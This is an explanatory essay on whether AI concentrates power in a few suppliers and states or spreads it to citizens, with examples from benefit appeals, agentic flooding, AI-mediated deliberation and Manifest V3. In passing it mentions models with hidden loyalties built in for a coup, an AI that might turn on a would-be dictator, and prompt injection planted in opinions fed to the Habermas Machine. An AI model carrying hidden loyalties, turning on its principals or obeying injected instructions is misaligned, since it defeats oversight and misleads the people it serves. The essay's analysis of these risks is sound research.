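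The profile reports that experts disagree about which dynamic matters most. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stayed at the level it had reached in December 2025, she would expect some concentration of power but nothing outside the historical range. Her argument depends on AI becoming able to do most or all human work. The survey of AI researchers that she cites gives a 50% chance that AI can do all human tasks by 2047, but puts the automation of all occupations at 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so neither date deserves much confidence.

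Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into economic, ideological, military and political sources. These sources are partly independent, which has helped societies recover when one group gained too much of any of them. People could still spread rival ideas or threaten unrest if a rich elite captured the government, and a state that built up its police still needed workers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI is unusual because it could weaken citizens in all four areas at once.

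| Source of power | What gives citizens leverage | How AI could weaken it | What supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Employers and the state need their labour | AI does the work, and owners of capital keep most of the gains | Research on automation displacing workers since the 1980s; the extension to AI is a forecast |
| Ideological | Beliefs come from many separate places | Many people rely on a few similar models | Experiments on how well AI persuades; the effect on a whole society is inferred |
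| Political | The state needs broad cooperation to keep order | Surveillance makes it cheaper to target dissenters | Research on digital surveillance; the effect on democracies is less certain |
| Military | The state needs soldiers, who can refuse | Autonomous weapons replace soldiers | Mainly projection, since these systems are largely still in development |

The claim that all four will weaken together is the most important part of the argument and has the least direct evidence. The evidence on jobs or persuasion does not show whether citizens could still offset a loss in one area with strength in another.

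### How few companies supply the models

A less dramatic version of this view holds that if many public offices rent their AI from the same few companies, those companies gain influence over all of them, even without a coup. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues identify three points where this can happen. A few firms make the chips and the machines that produce them. A few cloud providers run most of the models and can slow down or cut off a customer. And each developer writes a document, often called a constitution or model specification, that sets out how its model should behave.

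Influence through that document is the hardest to notice. A government knows at once when it loses access to chips, but one that buys a model may never examine the judgements it inherits from the developer about which arguments are reasonable and which requests to refuse. Agencies can often change some of these judgements through their own instructions, but many lack the staff or the mandate to try.

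Google supplies AI for unemployment insurance to Nevada, Utah and New Hampshire. Three states are a small sample, and a proper measure of concentration would count how many public decisions pass through each company's models. Researchers track capability more closely. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index. In a table of models that runs to May 2026, systems from four American companies, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, scored 155 or more, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 158.2. This suggests that a government which insists on the very best model has few suppliers to choose from, but the scores are not evidence of who holds the contracts.

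Most governments can manage without the best AI model. With an open-weight model, like the one in Colorado, an agency also avoids the risk that the developer will withdraw or quietly alter it. Epoch finds that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

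Estimates of the lag depend on the measure used. Eight points is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the gap at about seven months. A lag of four to eight months seems a fair estimate.

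The few months by which open-weight models lag matter very little to an agency that drafts benefit rulings. If last winter's best model was good enough for the job, the agency can now run a similar one on its own servers. A few months could matter a great deal if one developer races ahead of everyone, because the worry in that case is that AI will start to speed up its own development. The short lag is therefore a good answer to fears about dependence on suppliers but a much weaker answer to fears about coups.

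Even for ordinary offices, open models are an incomplete answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that they run on the same scarce chips as closed ones. They also usually come without the support, documentation and contractual guarantees that procurement departments look for. In a group of small countries, one capable member could adapt a model for the rest, but the group would still have to agree on whose values to put into it.

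*All Watched Over*, a 2026 essay, compares today's AI to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, which many people on the left saw as machines of the military and big business. Small, cheap personal computers later spread that power more widely. So far AI is concentrating power instead, because developers get better models by using more computing power, data and electricity. The essay warns that power could concentrate by default, but holds that people and legislators can still choose otherwise.

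### One model in five offices

Sharing a supplier has another effect, which does not depend on the supplier's intentions. Suppose a person applies for help at five offices, and each wrongly refuses 20% of valid claims. If the offices make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five refuse the same person is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032%.

If all five use one model, and it makes the same mistake about the same person every time, the chance that all five refuse someone with a valid claim is 20%. Out of 10,000 people with valid claims, about 2,000 would be refused everywhere, compared with about 3 if the five made their mistakes independently.

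Each office is as accurate as before, and the total number of wrong refusals is the same. With independent errors, about 67% of people get at least one wrong refusal, but nearly all of them succeed at another office. With the shared model, 80% are never wrongly refused, and the other 20% are wrongly refused by every office. An audit of any single office would show the same error rate in both cases.

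The real world lies between these cases. Five offices with human staff may share a prejudice or read the same misleading document, and five programmes with different rules will not all refuse someone over the same fact, even if they use one model. But even a small overlap matters. If the offices give a common verdict in 10% of cases and judge independently in the rest, the chance that all five refuse is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.032%, or about 2%, which is more than sixty times the figure for independent errors.

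Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any of them would use alone. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested the idea on standard fairness-research datasets and found that systems trained on the same data reliably gave more uniform outcomes, so the same people did badly more often. Neither study examined decisions made in a benefits office.

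A shared model matters for political power mainly because whoever adjusts it changes the outcome in all five offices at once, as the head of the company behind COMPAS could do with bail. This would make a monoculture very useful to a tyrant, though it can also do harm without one.

### Rivals, refusals and the people who stand to lose

One remedy is to buy from several suppliers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want procurement rules that let agencies swap one model for another without rebuilding everything around it. They also want public systems to run different models on the same inputs and look for disagreements. This check would help expose a slant found in only one company's model, but it would be less useful for catching mistakes the models share, and they note that similar training produces similar biases.

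Suppliers can also restrain governments, as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models. But a measure that weakens one side may strengthen the other. Hadshar told Qureshi that audits for hidden loyalties would make it harder for a company to plan a coup, but would also stop a well-meaning company from building in a way to switch its systems off if a government abused them. Conversely, closer government oversight of AI companies could give officials more power to misuse.

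Others would rather build refusal into the AI. The 80,000 Hours profile suggests training systems to follow the law, so that an AI officer would reject an order to fire on protesters and a drafting tool would reject an instruction to punish strikers. This could in some ways work better than relying on humans, since software has no career to protect. But it would not fully replace human officials, who can delay an order that is lawful but cruel. Many abuses are legal, or become legal once the ruler changes the law. The law is also often vague, and a phrase such as "good reason" gives an AI system little ground for refusal.

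Monoculture is a problem here too. Thirty copies of one model provide far fewer independent chances for an objection than thirty referees do, because a cleverly worded order that gets past one copy will probably get past them all. The safeguard also lasts only until somebody can retrain the model or swap it for a more obedient one.

The strongest reason for optimism may be that extreme concentration would be bad for almost everyone, including most people who are powerful now. Generals, judges, billionaires and the heads of second-placed AI companies would all lose out to a tiny ruling group, and they have the means to resist. A would-be dictator would also have to trust the AI, which might turn on him. The profile takes these points seriously and says extreme concentration is far from guaranteed.

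But people with a common interest do not always act on it. They have to notice the danger in time, agree on what it is, and give something up now to prevent it. The profile's concern about epistemic interference is that AI could make each of these harder. Hadshar mentioned to Qureshi the hope that people will come to their senses once they realise how bad things could get, but said this does not seem to have happened before and she is not counting on it. Still, agency heads and the legislators who oversee them can protect their own positions fairly simply by not letting any single supplier or superior control every system they depend on.

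## The view that AI intermediaries spread power to citizens

The care worker has no say in which supplier her benefits agency uses, but she can have her own AI agent write her appeal. People who expect AI to spread power often start from cases like hers. Large institutions already have lawyers, analysts and press officers, so cheap expertise should do the most for people who had none.

On this view, AI helps citizens by making it easier to bring claims and strike bargains, and by helping large groups work out and state what they want.

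### When an appeal is worth the trouble

Suppose an office refuses a claimant £400. She has a 30% chance of winning an appeal, and preparing it would take time that she values at £150. The appeal would bring in £120 on average (0.3 × £400), which is less than her time is worth, so she doesn't appeal. If an AI agent could prepare the appeal for £1, she would appeal and gain £119 on average.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, rely on the same reasoning. They note that individuals rarely calculate this way, because stigma and dread also keep people from claiming, but that the model often describes whole populations well. Agents can also reduce the dread by handling follow-up calls and repeated explanations. Even before chatbots, reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services.

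The £1 in the example may be too high. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, the consultant Tom Loosemore describes asking an AI agent whether the council tax band on his house was fair. The agent reported that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and offered next steps. He stopped it there, but he believes it would have gathered the evidence, written the appeal and sent it for about 12p.

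Making appeals easier can also help people who never appeal. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1,000 people £400 each. If 50 of them appeal and win, the office still keeps £380,000 that it owes. If 800 do, it keeps only £80,000 and has to handle 800 appeals, so it has a much stronger reason to decide correctly the first time. This shifts power to claimants, because part of the office's power over them came from knowing that few would appeal.

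Cheaper appeals also make weak claims worth filing. If an appeal costs £150 and could win £400, it is worth making only if the chance of success is above 37.5%. If it costs £1, the chance need only be above 0.25%. Appellants who reason this way also don't count the time someone else must spend reading the appeal.

### Agentic flooding

Schmitz and colleagues call the result agentic flooding, which occurs when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a public service. They searched for cases in twelve countries, using language models to find candidate services and a human to check them. Of the 2,288 candidates, 84 services in eleven of the countries met their criteria. The hardest criterion to meet was that an official or a reputable outside source had publicly blamed AI for the surge.

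The word "agentic" slightly overstates the evidence, because in 87% of the cases people used a language model to write text and did everything else by hand. Schmitz and colleagues classify 90% of the cases as more complex requests and 60% as more numerous ones, and many cases are both. German social courts have received submissions of over 4,000 pages, and some of these courts largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025.

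British officials report similar problems. According to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian, the head of a body for council lawyers says that a complaint to a local authority used to run to about two pages and is now typically ten times as long. Some cite laws from other countries or laws that do not exist. Recipients pay to deal with this, and one employer, whose former employee is challenging a dismissal, expects legal costs of about £30,000 before the case is heard.

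Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain so far as moderate, and they do not claim that AI caused any particular surge. Only 25 of their cases include figures over time, and some of those figures started rising before ChatGPT existed. Their method probably also favours long letters full of bullet points, because officials can recognise these as AI-written. A short online form filled in by an agent looks like any other, so the dataset may miss much of what agents do.

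### Whether AI caused the rise in British benefit appeals

Loosemore says that British benefit appeals have risen by over 60% since the first AI tools for claimants appeared in 2022. The official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) shows a 55% rise in a single year, from 30,000 appeals received by the tribunal in April to June 2025 to 46,000 in the same months of 2026.

But the timing doesn't fit his explanation well. After recovering from the pandemic, appeals stayed fairly stable from spring 2022 until autumn 2025, so claimants had ChatGPT for almost three years without a lasting rise. The latest figure is also only the highest since the end of 2019, when people appealed in similar numbers without chatbots.

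The rise fits agents better than chatbots, since Loosemore dates the arrival of agents to the end of 2025. Yet Schmitz and colleagues found little sign that people were using agents to navigate government websites. At about the same time, the Department for Work and Pensions also began refusing a larger share of new claims for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit that accounts for 59% of the appeals. Benefits and Work's *PIP assessments continue to get tougher* reports that the success rate of these claims fell from 43% to 37% in the year to April 2026. Refusals therefore rose from 57 to 63 per 100 claims, or by about 11%. If the number of claims and people's willingness to appeal had stayed the same, PIP appeals would also have risen by about 11%. They rose by 52%, so harsher decisions alone do not seem to explain the jump either.

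Part of the rest may come from the stage before an appeal. Since 2013, most claimants have had to ask the department to reconsider its decision before they can go to the tribunal (Institute for Fiscal Studies, *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, 2026). Benefits and Work says the department has become much faster at this. If it has been clearing a backlog, a large batch of people would have reached the tribunal at once, and the surge could fade even if people keep using chatbots.

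A more direct test is the share of people who appealed after losing at the reconsideration stage or winning too little. If AI has made appeals easier, this share should rise. The *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* put it at 34% for initial decisions between 2021 and 2025, measured against all completed reconsiderations. The equivalent in the *Personal Independence Payment statistics to July 2021*, which go back to 2013, was 39%. For people whose existing award was under review, the share rose from 33% to 37% between two overlapping periods. This does not look like a general effect of AI, but averages over five years or more would hardly show a change that began a few months ago.

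The success rate is even less informative for now. Claimants won 60% of the appeals that reached a hearing in April to June 2026, the same as a year earlier, but this doesn't show that the extra appeals are as good as the old ones. The average case took 37 weeks, so most of the cases the tribunal closed that quarter had probably arrived before the surge. The quality of the new appeals should start to show in the 2027 figures.

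Trends in other tribunals are mixed. Immigration and asylum appeals fell by 21% over the same year, although people in those cases can use chatbots too. The evidence of AI's effect is stronger in employment tribunals, where new single claims rose by 28%. IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* reports that applications for interim relief, an emergency order that keeps a dismissed worker in pay, have risen from about 20 a year across Great Britain to about 20 a month at each regional office. The senior judge for England and Wales sees no sign of the redundancies that usually cause such increases, and many of the applications include large amounts of AI-written paperwork. A new employment law may also have encouraged people to claim, though.

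AI probably accounts for some of the rise in benefit appeals, since a free drafting service would likely make some difference. But the published figures do not isolate its effect, and Loosemore's comparison with 2022 makes a sudden change in 2025 look gradual. Monthly figures for the share of refused claimants who appeal, and a sample of their letters, would be much better evidence of AI's effect.

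### Bargaining without the state

Appeals help people who already have a right to something. The economist Ronald Coase studied conflicts that the parties could settle with a deal, and why they usually don't.

Suppose a factory earns an extra £50,000 a year by emitting fumes, and the fumes do £8 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or £80,000 in total. If bargaining is free, the fumes stop whether the residents have a right to clean air or the factory has a right to pollute. In the first case, the factory would have to offer the residents at least £80,000 for permission to pollute, which is more than the £50,000 it would earn. In the second, the residents could offer the factory £60,000 to stop. Each resident would pay £6 to avoid £8 of harm, and the factory would get £10,000 more than it earns from the fumes.

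However, bargaining is not free. If finding the others, agreeing on an offer and collecting the money costs each resident £10 in time and trouble, nobody will do it to avoid £8 of harm, and a factory with the right to pollute will keep polluting. Economists call these obstacles transaction costs, and they are a common argument for having the government limit pollution instead.

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that much more capable AI agents could remove most of the obstacles to bargaining. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In his scenario, everyone has an agent that knows their preferences in detail. Ten thousand residents' agents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price to a factory. The agent of a family with an asthmatic child could charge diesel lorries more to use their street, and drop the charge for a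 neighbour on her way to hospital to give birth. Ordinary people would be able to bargain as a group, as only organised interests can now, and a company could no longer rely on its opponents being too scattered to respond.

If a developer needs every homeowner's consent, each owner may be tempted to demand a fortune. Krier suggests that homeowners join a club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into one offer at a common price. He says that homeowners then do best by entering their true minimum. This seems too optimistic if everyone has to agree, since the person with the highest minimum sets the price and can gain by exaggerating it, as long as the developer will still pay. His other remedy, a regular tax on whatever price an owner names, looks stronger because claiming that a house is worth £10 million would soon become expensive.

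The factory example has the opposite problem when the residents are the ones paying, because each would prefer to let the other 9,999 pay. An agent loyal to its user might well advise this. Easy communication does not remove that incentive, but a coalition could make its offer conditional on everyone contributing.

The bigger issue for political power is who starts with which rights. In one version of the example the residents get clean air free, and in the other they pay £60,000 for it. Krier agrees that this difference matters, that poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need the money, and that democratic politics should settle the starting point. He also wants questions such as the character of a neighbourhood to be decided by equal votes rather than payments. So agents can make a right much more useful to citizens who hold it, but someone else has to grant them that right.

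Bargaining is also weaker against the state than against a company. A court can enforce a contract with a factory, but rulers who promise to restrain themselves can break the promise later. Krier hopes that public records of deals and automated audits would discourage them from doing so. His scheme also leaves the state several jobs, including enforcing contracts and preventing catastrophes such as engineered pandemics. The care worker would still have little to bargain with, since the agency handling her claim is supposed to apply the law rather than negotiate a deal with her.

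In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. They expect agents to make it cheaper to search, communicate and agree contracts, but also to create new problems, including congestion and prices that are deliberately hard to compare. They consider the net effect on welfare an empirical question. Congestion could undo some of the benefits Krier promises, because if one factory can send 10,000 individually tailored proposals for almost nothing, so can every other company in the area.

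### Agents that work for their users

All this assumes that a person's agent acts in her interest. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that by default it won't. They distinguish representatives, such as lawyers, who act for one party, from go-betweens, such as matchmakers, who move back and forth between parties. Today's large internet platforms are go-betweens that take a cut from both sides and shape what each can do. A platform agent would do the same, but with far more intimate knowledge of its user and the ability to act for her.

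An agent advocate would represent only its user's interests. It could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where she could see what it does and what it stores. It could read a platform's pages for her and bring back what she wants without the adverts, or deal directly with the other party's advocate. If the care worker's agent came from a company that also sold software to her benefits agency, an agent advocate would be a real improvement, because she would not have to trust the company not to tell its agent to go easy on the agency.

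Krier disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about whether the market will supply such agents. Krier expects users to abandon a disloyal agent quickly because switching will be very easy. Kapoor and colleagues expect switching to get harder, since an agent that has learned about someone for years serves that person better than a new one can. They add that the platforms already have the users, the data and billions in AI investments to recoup. They therefore call for public measures: access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, open standards that let different agents work together, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

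Krier also accepts that some people would need a publicly funded agent, much like a public defender. This could work well for appeals. But if people use government-funded agents against the government, it matters a lot who writes the agents' instructions.

### Finding out what a public wants

So far the citizen has acted alone or in a coalition with a single aim. Democratic politics also needs a way for people who disagree to reach a position, and AI intermediaries could help here too.

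One approach is to predict what people would say. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, the thesis that discusses digital twins, tested this with volunteers during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The volunteers chose between random pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. Six language models, trained on some of these choices, predicted the rest better than a rule that assumes left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters Bolsonaro's. Such predictions also made a small sample of volunteers a better guide to what the whole group wanted. This information is useful because voters can only accept or reject a party's programme as a whole. But the study was a research exercise, and predicting someone's vote correctly does not mean that they have voted.

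The Habermas Machine keeps people in the process. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in rounds:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view.
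3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

The experiments had 5,734 participants, all in Britain. In a direct comparison, one member of each group also wrote statements as a human mediator, and participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Groups were less divided afterwards. The team then found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a sample resembling the British population.

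A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The machine also does not check facts or keep a discussion on topic, and a budget is harder to agree on than a paragraph. Because the model takes in participants' own text, it is exposed to prompt injection, where someone hides an instruction to the model inside what looks like an opinion. The thesis on digital twins examines this attack in similar deliberations and finds that its effect depends on how opinions are balanced and on the rhetoric used. No government had to act on the statements, so the experiments test whether a machine can help people agree but not whether their agreement affects what a government does.

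Taiwan came closer to that. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, asking people to discuss online scams. It selected 447 volunteers who together resembled the population, and they met online in small groups, where AI helped run and summarise the discussions. Participants strongly backed making platforms responsible for fraudulent adverts. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law requiring platforms to verify who is paying for an advert. It is hard to know how much the assembly contributed to the law, because scams were already a prominent issue and the ministry chose the topic. Still, the assembly gave the government public backing against some very large companies.

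The consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025 was much more open. The county used Polis, a website where people post short statements and vote on each other's. Nearly 8,000 residents took part, submitting around 4,000 ideas and casting over a million votes. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results, which showed wide agreement on many local matters. County leaders used the results as material for a 25-year plan, but they decided what to include. Residents chose whether to take part, so an idea with 80% support on the site may have had less in the county.

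In Lazar's terms, these projects increase people's power to work out and express a common view. They do little to reduce officials' power over the decision, since officials chose whether to ask, what to ask about and what to do with the answer. The public's view can still matter, because a government that ignores a clear and public result may lose votes at the next election. A binding duty to reply in detail, or to hold a vote in the legislature, would give participants more influence over the decision.

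Selection by lot also has the practical advantage of limiting what one person can gain by sending many AI-written submissions. RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* warns that governments are unprepared to find a genuine signal in huge numbers of AI-written consultation responses. When Japan consulted on its energy plan, the authorities blocked some submissions by internet address. An agent that can write 1,000 letters makes its user look like many people in an ordinary consultation, but it cannot win her more than one of the 447 seats.

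### Stronger agents on the other side

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects citizens to lose power even if everyone gets a loyal AI agent. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, he asks whether companies and states will get agents too. They probably will, and they can spend far more on them.

Big companies already have better lawyers than most people, but Kulveit points out that both sides currently think with human brains, so an individual who is as clever as anyone at a company can sometimes outwit it. If she relies on a cheap model and the company uses one with a vast computing budget, he thinks the company would probably win. AI may also help organisations more than individuals, because it could remove much of the friction that arises when employees who have to think together misunderstand one another. A company's AI agents can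 share information and a single goal, while citizens' agents would serve many different goals.

The size of this advantage is unknown. Kulveit's research group tried to study how AI systems of different strengths bargain with one another, but had to cut almost all of the work for lack of money. He says anyone who places hope in AI representatives should be very curious about the answer.

Defenders have some good replies. One commenter on Kulveit's post argues that personal agents with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies would not be the only ones able to coordinate well. Krier's coalition of residents depends on this. Krier also observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and expects agents to become similarly cheap. Another commenter proposes that the government assign each citizen an equally powerful AI and have them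 all debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. That would address inequality between agents but give the government control of them all.

The advantage of a stronger agent should also depend on the kind of contest. The care worker's appeal depends on whether she left for good reason and whether she can prove it. If her agent finds the manager's email about gaps in the night rota, even a model a hundred times more capable on the agency's side can do little to counter it. In a negotiation, a lobbying campaign or a long lawsuit, though, extra capability may keep helping. Cheap agents therefore seem most likely to help people where a clear rule exists and someone independent applies it. Kulveit similarly thinks that personal AI helps at the margin, but that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

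### Forty thousand appeals and time to read ten thousand

Even an independent tribunal can hear only as many cases as its staff have time to read. Suppose a tribunal receives 8,000 appeals a year and its staff can read 10,000, so everyone gets a hearing. If AI agents then make appeals easier to file and the number rises to 40,000, the staff can read only one in four, and whoever writes the rule for selecting appeals decides who is heard.

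Suppose half of the original 8,000 appeals deserved to succeed, and a quarter of the extra 32,000 do. There are now 12,000 good appeals instead of 4,000. If the office picks 10,000 at random to read, about 3,000 of those will be good. Fewer people get justice than before, although more are asking for it and the staff are working harder. A perfect sorting rule would find 10,000 good appeals.

Random selection is also unfair to people without agents, who give up first even when they have the better claims. Suppose someone without an agent has a 60% chance of winning £400. Her appeal used to be worth £240, more than the £150 it cost her to prepare. With only a one-in-four chance that anyone reads it, it is worth £60, and she gives up. The person with the agent, whose weaker case used to be worth £120, still appeals because it is now worth £30 and costs £1 to prepare.

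Real tribunals mostly make people wait instead of turning them away. The British benefits tribunal had 129,000 open cases at the end of June 2026, about a year's work at its current pace. New appeals explain only part of this backlog. An earlier edition of *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) shows that in 2025/26 the tribunal received 10% more appeals than the year before and closed 14% fewer. Waiting also sorts people, by favouring those who can manage without the money.

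Institutions have started to adopt more deliberate rules. UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints* says that one MP's office no longer answers ready-made campaign letters sent at the click of a button, so that it has time for individual constituents. Ombudsmen are limiting the length of complaints. Britain's information regulator insists that an AI-drafted request is still a request, but lets authorities refuse some repeated or organised ones. Each of these rules is defensible, but each disadvantages someone. The MP's rule, for instance, works against people who act together in the way campaigners have long encouraged.

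Fees are the bluntest rule and one of the quickest to introduce. With a £50 fee on top of the £1 agent, an appeal for £400 is worth making only if it has at least about a 13% chance of success. This stops hopeless appeals, but it also stops good ones from people who do not have £50. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing AI-written submissions. Schmitz and colleagues expect measures like this to stop most floods, but warn that they fall hardest on poorer and less digitally literate people, who would lose much of what they had gained from cheap claims.

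Institutions can also respond by using AI themselves. Governments did so in a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, and TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* lists AI sifting among the options that British bodies are considering. The care worker's agent would then write to a program, which would summarise her appeal or rank it for a person to read later. If the program drops her remark about staffing again, the appeal leaves her no better off. A flood of appeals can thus give officials a reason to depend more on the systems that prepare their decisions, which is the outcome that worries Niu.

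Those who favor making claims easy to file can reply that the shortage of tribunal capacity is a political choice. The Institute for Fiscal Studies calculates in *Rising demand has pushed tribunal backlogs to record levels* that about 13% more sitting days over four years could have offset the rise in social security appeals. The 55% jump would probably require more than that, but money could still solve the problem. The institute also puts the average wait at 35 weeks in early 2026, up from 18 at the start of 2013, and for most of that period AI could not have caused the increase.

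One person's complaint could also help others. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) recommends turning private benefits into collective ones. When someone makes a freedom-of-information request in public, for example, everyone can read the answer, so nobody has to ask again. Similarly, if fifty appeals to a benefits agency revealed the same mistake about staffing complaints, the agency would correct the rule and reopen the other cases without waiting for those people to appeal. mySociety also wants institutions to state openly what criteria they use to ration. It cites the British Academy, which uses a partial lottery to choose among applicants who score above a threshold. An agency could select appeals in a similar way, which would avoid the worst of pure random selection while giving less influence to whoever fine-tunes a ranking.

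The most complete remedy is to remove the need to apply. *When AI floods government services*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO Vector, suggests that governments could sometimes pay eligible people automatically. This would help many who would never have applied, with or without an agent. It works best for benefits that depend on facts the state already holds, such as age or income. The care worker's claim depends on why she left her job, and the agency's records may contain only her employer's version, so she would still need a way to tell the agency that its records are wrong.

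## The view that the outcome depends on who controls the system

The care worker can get a wrong record corrected only if somebody at the agency is required to listen to her and can change the result. Supporters of the fourth view think that such arrangements determine who gains power, and that the same AI can concentrate power in one office and spread it in another.

*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) calls AI "a power-enhancing technology" that helps its users do what they already want. One of its examples is Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The federal government has begun to reward vendors that use AI to quickly reject requests for treatment it considers wasteful. It could have used similar software to approve necessary treatment faster and reduce doctors' paperwork.

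People with access to the same software can do very different things with it. In an interview with Jacobsen in *Rewiring Democracy*, Sanders contrasts groups in Massachusetts that use AI to help them agree on policy proposals with the ruler of Dubai, who has promised to use it to plan legislation. Even with a better chatbot, Sanders could not do what the ruler can, because he lacks the ruler's authority.

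In this simple form, the claim is very hard to prove wrong, because whether the agency or the claimants gain power, one can say that AI strengthened that side. Testing the claim requires specifying beforehand who controls the system, what that control consists of, and what should happen as a result.

### A constitution with four requirements

In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) compares the design of AI infrastructure to a constitution because it determines who may do what before anyone argues about a particular decision. Each leading AI company trains its own model, owns the infrastructure the model runs on and can rewrite the terms of use on its own. Stanger calls this arrangement authoritarian in structure, even if the people in charge have good intentions.

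Running AI at home would not necessarily end a vendor's control over it. Laptops with a chip that can run a fairly capable model are due to go on sale in autumn 2026, but an agent on such a laptop may still follow permissions that its vendor wrote and can revise.

Stanger wants an architecture that meets four requirements:

1. Tiering: people have to prove who and where they are to use the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a pathogen, while everything else stays open to everyone.
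2. Privacy: operators can prove what software their machines are running, but cannot read what users do on them.
3. Federation: local organisations run their own parts of the system and connect them through open protocols, so no company controls the whole.
4. Portability: users can take their stored history to another provider, as they can with a phone number.

She considers portability the most important of the four because it turns the other three from principles into rights, since a company that broke its promises would lose its users. Portability works well for the care worker's own agent, because she can switch to another company's. It helps her much less against the unemployment office, because her state has only one. To challenge that office's tool, the care worker needs inspection and a working appeal more than the ability to switch.

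As an example of federation, Stanger imagines a county historical society with an AI that answers questions from local records and cites the box and folder for every answer. The AI shuts down after three years unless the society's board votes to renew it. She would start with 100 to 150 libraries and similar institutions, at an estimated cost of $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years.

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* gives some reasons to doubt that community control would work smoothly. People who attend meetings are not a random sample of the community, so an organised minority can capture a local board. Small organisations also need someone to pay for computing power, set common standards and settle disputes. The essay's preferred alternative is a system in which those in power answer to several authorities at once.

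Stanger says her practices already run at state scale in Taiwan, but her main example is the citizens' assembly on online scams. The assembly provides evidence about deliberation but does not test whether portable or federated AI keeps power dispersed.

### Ad blockers and Manifest V3

Older software that also promised to act for its users provides better evidence. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) compare ad blockers, recommender systems, spam filters and robo-advisers (automated investment services). Other researchers have had time to study all four at length. Gamba and colleagues chose them to cover outcomes ranging from lasting community control to none, and used the existing research to trace who decided what each technology ran on, what it could know and what it aimed for.

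An ad blocker checks a web page's requests against a list of advertising addresses and blocks the ones that match. For years, volunteers maintained the main list, EasyList, in public. Anyone could propose a change, and anyone who disagreed with a decision could copy the list and run their own version. In 2011 the company behind Adblock Plus began allowing ads that met its criteria for being unobtrusive, and it charged large advertisers for this. The developer of a rival blocker, uBlock Origin, refused to do the same, so users could still choose.

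Then Google, the largest seller of those ads, helped found a coalition of advertising and publishing companies. The coalition published standards for acceptable ads in 2017, and from 2019 Google's Chrome browser applied them to everyone. Consumer groups and list volunteers had no formal seat in the coalition, and it had no procedure for challenging a standard.

Google also changed the system for browser extensions, which are add-on programs such as ad blockers. Under the old system, Manifest V2, an ad blocker's own code could examine each request as the page sent it and decide whether to block it. Under Manifest V3, the ad blocker gives Chrome blocking rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Google limits the number of rules, and the ad blocker can use only the types of rule that Chrome supports.

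Google argued that this would make extensions faster and safer, since a malicious extension that can alter any request can also steal data. The digital-rights group EFF (2021) disputed both claims. It wanted Google to let developers choose either method and to review more closely the extensions that used the old one. It also pointed out that more than two-thirds of users had Chrome, so developers would have to adapt to whatever Google decided or lose most of their audience.

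Developers did win some concessions. Google's *Improving content filtering in Manifest V3* explains that the company at first let each extension add only 5,000 rules between updates. AdGuard, another ad blocker, reported that popular lists change more than 2,600 times a week, and that a quarter of the users who add custom lists needed more than 5,000 rules. Google raised the limit to 30,000 for the types of rule it considered safe, but kept the basic design. According to EFF, when a Mozilla engineer proposed a compromise on another part of Manifest V3, an Apple representative supported it but Google rejected it.

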